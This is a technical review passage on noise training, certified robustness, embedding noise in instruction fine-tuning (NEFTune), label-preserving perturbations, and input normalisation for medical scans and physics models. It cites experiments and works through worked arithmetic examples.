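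These results make it difficult to compare defences across benchmarks. If one method scores 80% on one dataset and another scores 45% on a different one, the gap may come entirely from the images. Brightening or darkening CIFAR10 also changed robust accuracy considerably, so two collections of the same objects under different lighting could give different scores. A dataset that is harder to classify is not always harder to defend. Keeping only the outlines of the clothes in Fashion-MNIST lowered clean accuracy with normal training from 92.7% to 88.3%, but raised robust accuracy with adversarial training from 65.3% to 86.6%. A fair comparison has to test both methods with the same preprocessing, attack limit and images, preferably images like those the system will receive.

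### Small balls and large changes

Gaussian smoothing gives weak guarantees when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately. A perturbation that changes all d inputs by ε has length ε√d, so a radius of R only guarantees protection up to R/√d per pixel. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers changes of about three brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR10 and less than half a level on a 224 × 224 photograph. Covering the usual limit of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR10 and 12.2 on the larger photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of CIFAR10 images at a radius of 1.5.

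This guarantee is the largest that can be proved from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues show that for any perturbation longer than R, some network with the same vote shares would change its answer. They suspect that other noise distributions could suit other types of perturbation. Higher resolution does not improve the guarantee per pixel, R/√d. Doubling an image's width and height makes it possible to double σ and R, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, but it also doubles √d.

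Many everyday changes to an image are far longer than any certified radius. Brightening every pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph by 0.05, which people would barely notice, has a length of 19, and putting a black sticker 30 pixels square on a mid-grey surface has a length of 26. The certificate does not cover these changes, although the system may still classify the images correctly, and training with noise helps with some ordinary corruptions.

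Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on such changes without limiting their size. The changes included geometric masks, added objects, artistic styles and the corruptions of ImageNet-C. Averaged over the types of change, even the most robust model went from a right answer to a wrong one on about 10% of the images. Six people classified masked images from ten categories with over 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. Most of the models tested on the same task often became much less accurate even when the masks were faint. Training a network on masked images helped it with masks of other shapes but not with masks of other colours.

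Increasing the noise until the certified ball includes such changes is not practical. With 100,000 unanimous votes, a radius of 19 requires a σ of about 5, which is five times the range from black to white. Few objects would be recognisable under that much noise, and a ball that large may include images whose correct label is different.

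## How does noise change a network's internal representations?

Denoising autoencoders are the simplest case because they learn only to remove noise. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent et al., 2008) introduced them.

An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input x into hidden activations h = φ(Wx + b), and a decoder, which reconstructs x from h. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstruction and x. If the network has at least as many hidden units as inputs, it can do this by copying x, and its representation is then no more useful than the raw data.

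Vincent and colleagues set a random share of the input pixels to zero and trained the network to reconstruct the clean image. Copying the input would leave those pixels at zero, so the network has to predict them from the others. Its hidden units must therefore encode which pixels tend to occur together.

### What the best denoiser learns

The simplest example has one input x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns it into z. Copying z gives an average squared error of σ². The best denoiser shrinks z instead:

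r(z) = z · s² / (s² + σ²)

Its correction is therefore

r(z) − z = −σ² · z / (s² + σ²)

The noisy values are normally distributed with variance s² + σ², so the logarithm of their density is −z²/(2(s² + σ²)) plus a constant, and its slope is −z/(s² + σ²). The correction is therefore exactly σ² times this slope. With s = 1, σ = 0.5 and z = 2, the slope is −1.6 and the correction is 0.25 × −1.6 = −0.4, so the output is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

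The slope points towards values that are more common in the data. With several inputs, the correction also depends on how they are related. In the patient table, for example, older patients tend to have fewer platelets. Suppose two noisy records have standardised age and platelet count of (1, −1) and (1, 1). With σ = 0.5, the best linear denoiser changes the first to (0.87, −0.87) and the second to (0.52, 0.52). It corrects the second more because that combination is rarer, which requires it to have learned the correlation.

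In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data-Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2014) proved that as the noise shrinks, the best denoiser's correction divided by the noise variance σ² approaches the gradient of the data's log density, called the score. Diffusion models use the same relation to move an image towards more probable images at each denoising step.

### Features in noisy autoencoders

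Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, looked at what individual hidden units learned from 10,000 MNIST digits. Without noise, most features had no interesting structure. As input noise increased, the units responded to larger pieces of a digit. Noise on the hidden activations produced features that resembled whole strokes.

Larger autoencoders, with 2,000 hidden units, also served as the starting point for classifiers. After pretraining without noise, the classifier got 164 of 10,000 test digits wrong. Input noise during pretraining reduced this to 145, and adding dropout on the hidden units reduced it to 138. Using dropout while training the classifier as well reduced it to 99, so most of the improvement came from noise at that stage.

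### Do noisy hidden layers separate the classes?

Poole and colleagues end with a hypothesis about why noise in the hidden layers helps classifiers. Noise turns each example's representation into a small cloud. If the clouds of two classes overlap, the network will confuse them, so training should move the classes apart. Examples of the same class need the same label, so training should also draw their representations together.

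Suppose a hidden activation averages −a for one class and a for the other, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 is added to it. A boundary at zero misclassifies 16% of the noisy values if a = 0.5, but only 0.1% if a = 1.5, so training can lower the loss by increasing a. The easiest way to do this is to multiply every activation by three, but that also triples the differences within each class. A fair test of whether noise separates the classes therefore has to compare the distance between them with the spread within each.

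Poole and colleagues measured how noise changed the activations of a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units, though they did not run that test. Noise made the activations sparser, meaning that each digit activated fewer units and each unit responded to fewer digits. It also reduced the correlations between units and spread the variance over more directions. The network made 154 errors on MNIST without noise, 110 with dropout and 85 with Gaussian noise on the inputs and hidden activations.

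The sparser activations may be a way of blocking noise. A ReLU whose input is well below zero still outputs zero when a small disturbance from the previous layer shifts that input, so it does not pass the disturbance on.

Dapello and colleagues later measured the geometry of such representations in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021). In networks with noisy activations, the clouds for clean and attacked images overlapped, which makes it harder for an attack to produce a distinct response. They also found a trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. These results support the picture of noise clouds. However, overlap between two versions of one image is different from separation between classes, so the hypothesis of Poole and colleagues remains plausible but largely untested.

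### Noise shaped by the network's own activations

In their 2026 experiments, Preble and colleagues froze every layer up to the noise. The clean activations in the noisy layer therefore stayed the same, so the experiments could not test whether noise moves the classes apart there. Only the later layers could change, by learning to rely on different parts of the representation.

Structured noise has the same covariance as the changes a disturbance, such as blur, causes in the activations. Suppose a layer has 100 activations and the noise has a total variance of 50. Unstructured noise gives every direction a variance of 0.5. If blur mainly affects five directions, structured noise might give each of those a variance of 9 and each of the other 95 a variance of about 0.05. The later layers can then ignore the five noisy directions and use the rest, which contain little noise.

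Preble and colleagues also tested an intermediate form of noise, with a separate variance for each activation but no correlations. The table gives accuracy (%) on disturbed images, with the same total noise variance in every column.

| Disturbance | Equal variances | Separate variances | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 29 | 29 | 64 |
| Black square over part of the image | 44 | 48 | 78 |
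| Changed brightness | 44 | 61 | 84 |
| Strong adversarial attack | 4 | 8 | 33 |

For blur and the black square, nearly all the benefit came from the correlations between activations. Matching the variance of each activation alone was not enough, probably because these disturbances change many activations together.

Noise worked best in one of the three convolutional layers. Under a weaker attack, noise with full covariance gave 54% accuracy in the second layer, compared with 37% for noise with separate variances. In the first layer, separate variances did better, with 56% compared with 49%. The best strength depended on how the images were altered. Raising the variance per activation from 0.5 to 2 increased accuracy under attack from 45% to 55%, but reduced accuracy on moderately blurred images from 70% to 64%.

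Preble and colleagues take the loss of accuracy on clean images as a sign that their noise does not have the ideal shape. Ideal noise would vary least in the direction that separates the classes. When a disturbance moves images in that direction, noise that imitates it hides information the classifier needs.

### Texture and shape

Noise can also change which features an image network uses. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture, while people mostly chose the shape. A network's shape bias is the share of its decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either cue.

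Gaussian noise hides fine texture more than large outlines, so training with it should encourage a network to use shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that data augmentation affected networks' bias towards texture much more than the architecture or the training objective did. They combined noise with blur, colour distortion and random crops that kept more of each image. When shape and texture indicated different classes, the resulting networks classified most images by shape. This result is for the whole combination, so it does not show how much noise contributed.

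They also found that shape information could be read from the hidden layers of networks that classified by texture. Augmentation may therefore change how much the final decision depends on shape information already in the network, rather than add that information.

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on different combinations of photographs, edge maps and stylised images, and found no clear correlation between shape bias and robustness. Shape bias could plausibly help, since corruptions often damage texture and leave the outline visible. Training on stylised images did improve robustness, but Mummadi and colleagues attribute this to the variety of styles and regard the shape bias as a by-product.

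Adversarial training is another counterexample. Zhang and Zhu reported in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) that it makes networks rely more on shape. Yet in the experiments by Rusak and colleagues, adversarial training made a network far less accurate in fog, which can make outlines too faint for a network that relies on them.

### Noise on word embeddings

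A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding, to which random numbers can be added. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added noise to these vectors during instruction fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. The finished model is used without noise.

NEFTune draws a random number between −1 and 1 for every value in the embeddings and multiplies it by

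α / √(L · d)

where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of values per embedding and α sets the strength. The noise vector for the whole text then has a length of about α/√3, however long the text is. LLaMA-2-7B, the main model in the tests, has d = 4,096. With α = 5 and 512 tokens, each value changes by at most 0.0035, and the noise level is σ = 0.002 in embedding units. A text a quarter as long receives twice as much noise per value. The right α also depends on the size of the model's embeddings, just as the right σ for an image depends on the pixel scale.

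The noise in the main experiments was too weak to turn one token into another. In a sample of 5,200 training texts, every noisy embedding stayed closest to its original token for α up to 15, the largest value in those experiments. At α of 25 and above, some noisy embeddings were closer to a different token.

Jain and colleagues scored the models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B, with average answer lengths in characters.

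| Training data | Win rate, no noise (%) | Win rate, noise (%) | Length of training answers | Length, no noise | Length, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8 | 64.7 | 270 | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3 | 79.6 | 1,356 | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7 | 76.3 | 1,277 | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0 | 70.6 | 649 | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The 35-point gain on Alpaca depends heavily on the judge. When ChatGPT judged the answers instead of GPT-4, the win rate rose by 14 points, from 48.3% to 62.6%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so the noise seems to have affected how the models answered more than the knowledge they contained.

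### Longer answers or better ones?

Noise made the answers longer on all four datasets, and both human and machine judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from the other effects of noise, using LLaMA-1 trained on Alpaca. The model's win rate was 32.4% when trained without noise and 62.0% when trained with it. Preventing the model trained without noise from stopping early made its answers slightly longer than the noise-trained model's, but raised its win rate only to 38.6%. Asking it for long and comprehensive answers raised its win rate to 48.0%.

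Neither control is fully convincing. A model that cannot stop when it has finished is likely to add padding. The answers to the longer prompt averaged only 621 characters, compared with 1,058 for the noise-trained model. Replacing uniform noise with Gaussian noise gives better evidence that extra length does not always raise the score. On Alpaca, it increased the average length from 1,062 to 1,371 characters but slightly lowered the win rate.

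In a small human comparison, annotators preferred the noise-trained model on 88 of 140 instructions and judged another 22 to be draws. Its win rate excluding draws was 75%, compared with 93% when GPT-4 judged the same pairs of models. The annotators were the paper's authors. They saw the answers in random order, but a difference in length would still have been visible.

Jain and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the model from overfitting to the wording, format and length of the training answers. In line with this, the noise-trained model had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on another instruction dataset. Its answers to training prompts also shared fewer word sequences with the training answers. But reduced overfitting does not fully explain why its answers were longer. On Evol-Instruct, the answers of the model trained without noise were much shorter than the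 training answers, and noise brought the average length closer to that of the training data.

The changes inside the model are also unclear. The pattern of similarities between embeddings was almost the same with and without noise. When Jain and colleagues froze the embeddings during noisy training, the model's win rate, as judged by ChatGPT, was 61.1%, close to the 62.6% it reached when fully trained. Most of the effect must therefore come from changes in later layers, which they did not examine in detail. They acknowledge having no conclusive explanation of why the method works.

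### Replications

Independent tests have found smaller and less consistent gains. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared LLaMA-2-7B with and without NEFTune on seven training sets. NEFTune raised the AlpacaEval win rate on six of them, by 0.6 to 10.1 points, and lowered it by 2.6 points on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The average gain was 3.1 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of GPT-4, the average gain was only 0.2 points, and three of the seven scores fell. Changes on safety and helpfulness tests ranged from a fall of 3.9 points to a rise of 9.3.

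Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, provide a better check on length, because their training set of 1,000 long answers already produced long replies. Adding NEFTune changed the average length very little:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, no noise (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, noise (%) | Length, no noise (tokens) | Length, noise (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.00 | 7.88 | 1,732 | 1,801 |
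| Mistral-7B | 11.74 | 11.94 | 1,170 | 1,199 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.44 | 8.76 | 1,646 | 1,582 |

The gain for Llama-2-7B suggests that noise can improve answers without lengthening them much, but a difference of one or two points on 805 questions could be due to chance. *TACOS* (2025) reports a similar increase for the same model, from 8.12% to 9.64%, with a different set of 1,000 examples. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, Zhao and colleagues found that noise slightly helped two models and slightly hurt the third.

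Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, reports a more favourable result: a gain of about 25% on MT-Bench for Mistral-7B trained on conversations written by volunteers. It gives no further details, but notes that gains are usually smaller on synthetic data. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the same base model improved by only 3%, from 6.00 to 6.18, when trained on answers rewritten by another language model.

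*SymNoise* (2023) claims that a different form of embedding noise raises the Alpaca result to 69.0%. It takes NEFTune's 64.7% from the original paper rather than reproducing it, so the gap may partly reflect differences in training or evaluation.

Developers still use NEFTune, though sometimes at a different strength. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) trained a model to find companies, dates and amounts of money in financial text, adding uniform noise of "magnitude 0.1" to the embeddings. For a 50-token text and embeddings of 4,096 values, NEFTune with α = 5 changes each value by at most 0.011. If the 0.1 applies to each value, the noise was about nine times as strong and exceeded the level at which some tokens changed in the original tests.

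*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) moved the noise to the hidden layers with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. With noise in three layers, Mistral-7B scored 45.84 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 44.34 after ordinary fine-tuning. Other settings gave smaller gains or none, and the best of many settings can beat a single baseline by chance.

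## Can normalisation or noise change the problem being solved?

Normalisation and noise change the problem if the correct answer depends on what they make the network ignore. Training with noise teaches the network to ignore a disturbance, and per-sample normalisation removes an input's level and scale.

Adding noise preserves the problem only if x and x + ε have the same correct answer. Normalisation preserves it only if any two inputs that become identical after scaling had the same correct answer beforehand. Dataset-level standardisation always meets this condition because it is reversible. Clipping and per-sample normalisation can both violate it, as per-sample normalisation did with the solar plant near its maximum output.

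*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) calls a disturbance "label preserving" if it passes this test, and uses the condition to link robustness to accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 95% of clean inputs correctly and changes its answer on 3% of the disturbed copies. If the correct labels stay the same, the network must be right on at least 92% of those copies. If the disturbance changes the correct labels, the network can be wrong because it kept its original answer.

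### When noise makes the classes overlap

When a problem has a single input and two equally likely classes, one at 0 and the other at 1, the best boundary under Gaussian noise is at 0.5. Noise with standard deviation σ moves a value to the wrong side with probability Φ(−0.5/σ).

| Noise level σ | Errors of the best classifier on noisy inputs | Its confidence on a clean input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | almost 100% |
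| 0.25 | 2.3% | 99.97% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 88% |
| 1 | 31% | 62% |

At σ = 0.1 the classes remain separable. At σ = 0.5 even the best classifier is wrong on about 16% of noisy inputs, and neither more data nor a larger network would lower that rate. That classifier still gets both clean values right, but with less confidence.

The damage is greater if one class is rare. Suppose that 1 represents a faint lesion, which 1% of scans contain, and 0 represents a healthy scan. The best boundary is at 0.5 + σ² ln 99, which is 0.55 for σ = 0.1 but 1.65 for σ = 0.5. A network trained with the stronger noise assigns only a 7% probability of a lesion to a clean scan that contains one. It misses every lesion but still scores 99% accuracy on clean scans. Lowering the decision threshold from 50% to 1% would recover the lesions in this simple case, but only if someone noticed that the network was missing them.

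A lesion's size matters as well as its faintness. If a lesion brightens n pixels by c each, a network that has learned the lesion's location can pool them, for an effective separation of c√n. A lesion that brightens 100 pixels by 0.1 has a separation of 1, as in the table. One that brightens only four pixels by 0.1 has a separation of 0.2, and at σ = 0.5 the best possible classifier gets 42% of noisy cases wrong when the classes are equally common. Noise training can therefore preserve a network's ability to detect a large, faint shadow while teaching it to ignore a small spot of the same brightness.

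*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the problem in terms of each example's margin, its distance from the true class boundary. A disturbance larger than the margin can move an example across that boundary, making its label wrong, and training on it can push the learned boundary away from the true one. Accuracy on clean training examples may not change, because the learned boundary has moved away from them, so the loss of accuracy appears only in validation or test data.

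### Networks that ignore changes that matter

A network can learn to ignore changes that should alter its answer, even without injected noise. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an invertible image classifier, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its final activations. The classifier chooses a label using only some of those activations, one per class. Jacobsen and colleagues combined these class scores from one image with the remaining activations from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. With ImageNet photographs, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same.

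The classifier was about as accurate as ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based search also found approximate matches for ResNet-152, which is not designed to be invertible.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Once a few features predict the label, using the others does little to reduce this loss. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that revealed its class. An ordinary residual network made no errors with the pixel present but misclassified 74% of digits without it, compared with 90% for random guessing. In another version, the background texture revealed the class, and the error rate rose to 88% when they shuffled the textures.

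Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the activations the main classifier does not use. Training makes this prediction as difficult as possible, so information about the class has to go into the class scores. For the invertible network, the error rate fell from 57% to 35% without the pixel and from 74% to 60% with shuffled textures. Strong pixel noise might also have helped, since it would obscure a one-pixel code just as it obscures a small lesion. Obscuring a small detail is desirable if the detail is a shortcut, but not if it is a symptom.

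### Robustness to changes in the true label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training for robustness can make networks more likely to ignore changes that alter an image's correct label. Let ε* be the size of the smallest such change for a given image. A network that keeps its answer for all changes up to a limit above ε* must be wrong about some of the altered images. If the limit is below ε*, the network can still make mistakes on larger changes that leave the correct label the same.

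A single limit on the size of input changes could prevent both kinds of error only if every change that alters the label were larger than every change that does not. Simple distance measures do not meet this condition. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple was a change of length 19, but random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks were then robust to large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and made the test digit look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

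| Limit on the change | Relabelled, altered by algorithm | Relabelled, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 on average when successful) | 55% | – |
| Up to 0.3 in every pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 in every pixel | 37% | 88% |

The researchers then compared networks' predictions with the new human labels on the successful alterations. At the 0.3 limit, an ordinary network matched the new labels 33% of the time, while one trained against attacks of that size never did. These percentages are rough because few digits had changed label at this limit. At 0.4, the ordinary network matched 51% of the new labels and a defence called Binary-ABS matched 8%.

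The same problem affected a network whose developers had proved that it would be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits altered by the algorithm, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%, about the level of random guessing. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label in cases where that label was no longer right.

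Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this weakness, because MNIST digits are neat and centred, and few are ambiguous. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example of a feature that is too robust. It helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but is presumably little help in identifying 8s in general.

These networks were trained on worst-case perturbations, so the results apply only partly to random noise. Turning one of the 3s into a 5 took a coordinated change to 20 pixels, which random noise is very unlikely to produce. Noise training therefore probably causes less of this insensitivity than adversarial training. But a certificate from randomised smoothing would have the same flaw if its radius exceeded ε*.

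Robust training can also make a network's invariances more like those of people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that leave a network's response unchanged. People recognised the images generated for an adversarially trained network better than those for a standard one. This finding is compatible with the results on altered digits, because it concerns changes that a network ignores in general, while the digits were given small changes that reverse the correct answer.

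### Can better perturbation sets avoid the conflict?

Reducing the limit, which may have been too large, did not remove the problem on MNIST. Even networks trained for robustness to changes below 0.1 per pixel did worse on the relabelled digits than an ordinary network. For CIFAR10, Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 or 32/255 per pixel could alter how images looked to people. On that evidence, the usual limit of 8/255 is fairly safe, though some defences aim for 32/255.

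Another reply is to let the limit vary from one example to another. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a robustness requirement that follows the margins in the data. Suppose three training examples lie at 0 (class A), 1 (class B) and 10 (class A). A fixed radius of 2 would assign contradictory labels to points between 0 and 1, while a fixed radius of 0.4 would protect the example at 10 far less than is possible. Using half the distance to the nearest example of another class gives radii of 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5. The paper proves that its version of this idea still lets a nearest-neighbour classifier reach the right answers with enough data, provided that each input has only one correct label.

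Margins estimated from training data can still be too large. In MNIST, digits of different classes usually differ by nearly the full brightness range in at least one pixel. A margin of half that distance is close to 0.5 per pixel, yet people gave a different label to 88% of the hand-altered digits at a limit of 0.4. In the IMA method, which also estimates a separate margin for each example, a gradual decline in validation accuracy is a useful sign that the estimates are too large.

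No general formula for distance can solve the problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, it would solve the classification task, because a new image could take the label of its nearest neighbour. Human judgement can help with part of the problem. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports fairly high robustness to both kinds of error when a network trained on both kinds of example at once. People had to label the examples, because the earlier algorithm for generating them did not label them correctly.

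The same check improves measurements of robustness. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for decision models that use text and images, compared failure rates before and after checking that the labels of disturbed images still held. The check lowered the rate for every dataset and model, so some apparent failures came from disturbances that had changed the correct answer or made it unclear. In *INFACT* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about videos, three people reviewed 200 altered examples for each type of disturbance. The original answer was still correct in at least 99.5% of answerable cases for most types, but in 94.5% for misleading captions.

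### CT values have a physical meaning, MRI values do not

The same normalisation can be right for one type of medical scanner and wrong for another. A CT scanner reports density on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. MRI has no such scale, and the same tissue can have different values on different machines, or even in two scans from the same machine.

Suppose one MRI scanner records three tissues as 100, 200 and 300, and another records them as 250, 450 and 650. Standardising each scan by its own mean and standard deviation gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both cases. Dataset-level scaling would place the second scanner's darkest tissue between the first scanner's middle and brightest ones. Per-scan normalisation is appropriate here because the difference it removes comes from the scanner.

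On a CT scan, a similar shift might be a sign of disease. If a disease lowers every value in an organ by 20 Hounsfield units, per-image standardisation of a crop that contains only that organ removes the evidence completely. *Sinogram upsampling using Primal-Dual UNet for undersampled CT and radial MRI reconstruction* (2021) uses one scaling constant for the whole dataset because scaling each slice separately would discard information about tissue type.

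*nnU-Net* (2018) builds the distinction into a widely used pipeline for segmentation, the task of marking an organ or lesion in a scan. For CT, the pipeline collects the intensities inside the marked regions of the training scans, clips every scan to the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of those values, and standardises it with their mean and standard deviation. For other types of scan, it standardises each patient's scan separately. It picks the method by checking for "ct" in the dataset's description file, so an incorrect description would trigger the wrong normalisation.

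This rule is too simple for some instruments. PET scans, which measure how much of a radioactive tracer tissue absorbs, count as "not CT" and are normalised with per-scan statistics, but people sometimes outline tumours using fixed uptake thresholds. *Segmentation of Prostate Tumour Volumes from PET Images* (2024) therefore added a scheme that clips images according to such thresholds.

Per-scan statistics also depend on what the scan includes. Suppose brain tissue has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the background is 0. A spot of value 120 normalises to 1.4 if the brain fills half of the image, but to 2.2 if it fills a quarter. *No New-Net* (2018) calculates the statistics from the brain region alone, so the spot becomes 2.0 in both images. Normalising small patches separately causes a similar problem, because it removes information about how bright a patch is compared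 with the rest of the scan. *Improving the U-Net Configuration for Automated Delineation of Head and Neck Cancer* (2025) nevertheless prefers patch statistics for MRI, arguing that with whole-image statistics the mean and variance of a patch depend on its location, which can slow training.

### How much the choice matters in practice

For MRI, the choice between reasonable normalisation methods may matter little. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Intensity Normalisation Methods for 3D Knee MRI Segmentation*, Mills, Conaghan and Relton (2026) compared seven methods by training networks to mark the meniscus, a small piece of cartilage in the knee. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions with the Dice coefficient. All seven methods scored between 88.7% and 89.1% on scans from the training source, and between 78.3% and 79.1% on scans from another hospital.

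Matching each scan's histogram to a template from the training data scored highest on the outside scans, but its lead over per-scan standardisation was not statistically significant. The choice of method explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores on those scans, and differences between scans explained nearly all the rest. Normalisation did not come close to removing the ten-point drop between hospitals. All seven methods adapt to each scan, so the comparison does not show how much worse fixed dataset-level scaling would have been.

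The intensity range had a much larger effect in a study of strokes. Heras Rivera, Oswal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinically-Informed Preprocessing Improves Stroke Segmentation in Low-Resource Settings*, predicted the extent of brain damage from CT scans and from blood flow maps derived from them. They replaced nnU-Net's default ranges with narrower ones based on clinical thresholds and their own adjustments. For one type of scan, they replaced the default range of −3 to 342 Hounsfield units with 0 to 90, so a difference of 20 units grew from 6% of the range to 22%.

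The default range for the time blood takes to pass through tissue ran from −97 to 28.5 seconds. This time cannot be negative, so more than three quarters of the range was impossible. It was replaced with a range of 0 to 20 seconds.

Across ten splits of the data, the new preprocessing raised the mean Dice score from 0.162 to 0.224. It both narrowed the ranges and evened out the histogram, but the narrower ranges accounted for most of the gain on the best split. They raised the score there from 0.218 to 0.310 on their own, compared with 0.318 for the full method. The scores are low and varied considerably between splits, but they suggest that percentile limits can leave most of the input range filled with values irrelevant to the task.

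### When zero has to remain zero

In mechanics, a physical law can apply at the zero point. In *CANN–EUCLID*, Alheit, Kumar and Peirlinck (2026) trained networks to predict the elastic energy a material stores when stretched or compressed. The force in the material follows from how this energy changes with deformation. With no deformation, both the energy and the force must be zero.

A spring shows why mean subtraction breaks this rule. When stretched by u, it stores energy ½ku² and pulls back with force ku, where k is its stiffness. If the average stretch in the data is 0.2, subtracting the mean replaces u with u − 0.2. The model then gives the unstretched spring an energy of 0.02k and a force of −0.2k, when both should be zero.

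An ordinary network could learn constants that cancel the shift caused by subtracting an input's mean, but Alheit and colleagues use a network without such constants so that zero inputs always produce zero energy. One input is K = (J − 1)², where J is the deformed volume divided by the original volume, and one possible energy term is K² times a positive weight. If the mean of K is 0.04, subtracting it turns K² into (K − 0.04)². The energy is then lowest at J = 0.8 and J = 1.2, so the material would tend to shrink or swell in volume by 20% without any load.

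Alheit and colleagues therefore divide each input term by its largest absolute value in the dataset and subtract nothing. Zero stays at zero, no term exceeds 1 in size on the training data, and the mathematical condition that helps to guarantee a solution to the elastic equations still holds. Scaling matters because the network also contains exponential terms. With an input of 1,000 and a weight of 1, the exponential would be too large for a computer's standard number format. They found that rescaling made training substantially more reliable, especially with these terms. They also divide the forces by the largest measured force during training and restore the original scale afterwards.

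### Choosing a transformation

The choice can follow from what is known about the task:

1. List the changes that should leave the answer alone and the changes that should alter it. People who know how the data arise should help, since a uniform shift in brightness may be irrelevant on an MRI scan and a symptom on a CT scan.
2. Choose a normalisation that removes only irrelevant differences.

| What is known about the inputs | Suitable normalisation |
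|---|---|
| The values have fixed, meaningful units | Dataset-level statistics |
| The model relies on a physical zero | Division by a positive constant, without subtracting a mean |
| Level and scale depend only on the instrument | Per-sample statistics |
| Level and scale carry some useful information | Per-sample statistics, with the level and scale as extra inputs |

3. Clip values only where the answer stays the same beyond the limit, and check that decisive values fall inside it.
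4. Set the noise on each input from its measurement error, then compare it with the smallest difference Δ that can change the answer. For two equally common classes, the best possible error rate on noisy inputs is Φ(−Δ/2σ). If a difference of 50,000 platelets per µL can change a diagnosis, noise with σ = 10,000 gives an error rate of 0.6%, while σ = 50,000 gives 31%. If a disturbance changes the answer in a known way, change the target to match, as in the particle simulator.
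5. Ask people to label a sample of transformed inputs without showing them the original labels. If none of 200 labels changes, the true rate of change is probably below 1.5%.
6. Test the trained network on pairs that differ only in a decisive detail, such as the same scan with and without a small lesion, and count how often its answer changes. Report rare classes separately, because a network that misses every lesion can still have 99% accuracy.

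## How can preprocessing make a deployed system less safe?

Preprocessing that worked during training can fail after deployment when the sensors, surroundings or software change. The failure is easy to miss because scaling and clipping can make an abnormal raw reading look normal.

The failures in this section come from support requests, a troubleshooting guide and code comments in reinforcement learning and robotics. They involve systems that behaved badly or would not train, and none involves a reported injury. The evidence on corrupted images and language models comes from experiments, while the argument about clipping and hidden anomalies is mostly arithmetic.

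### Frozen statistics and clipping

Suppose a temperature sensor had a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C in the training data, and the system clips standardised values at 5. Every reading above 45 °C then becomes 5. A hot machine room at 46 °C and a fire at 400 °C give the network the same input, so it must respond to both in the same way.

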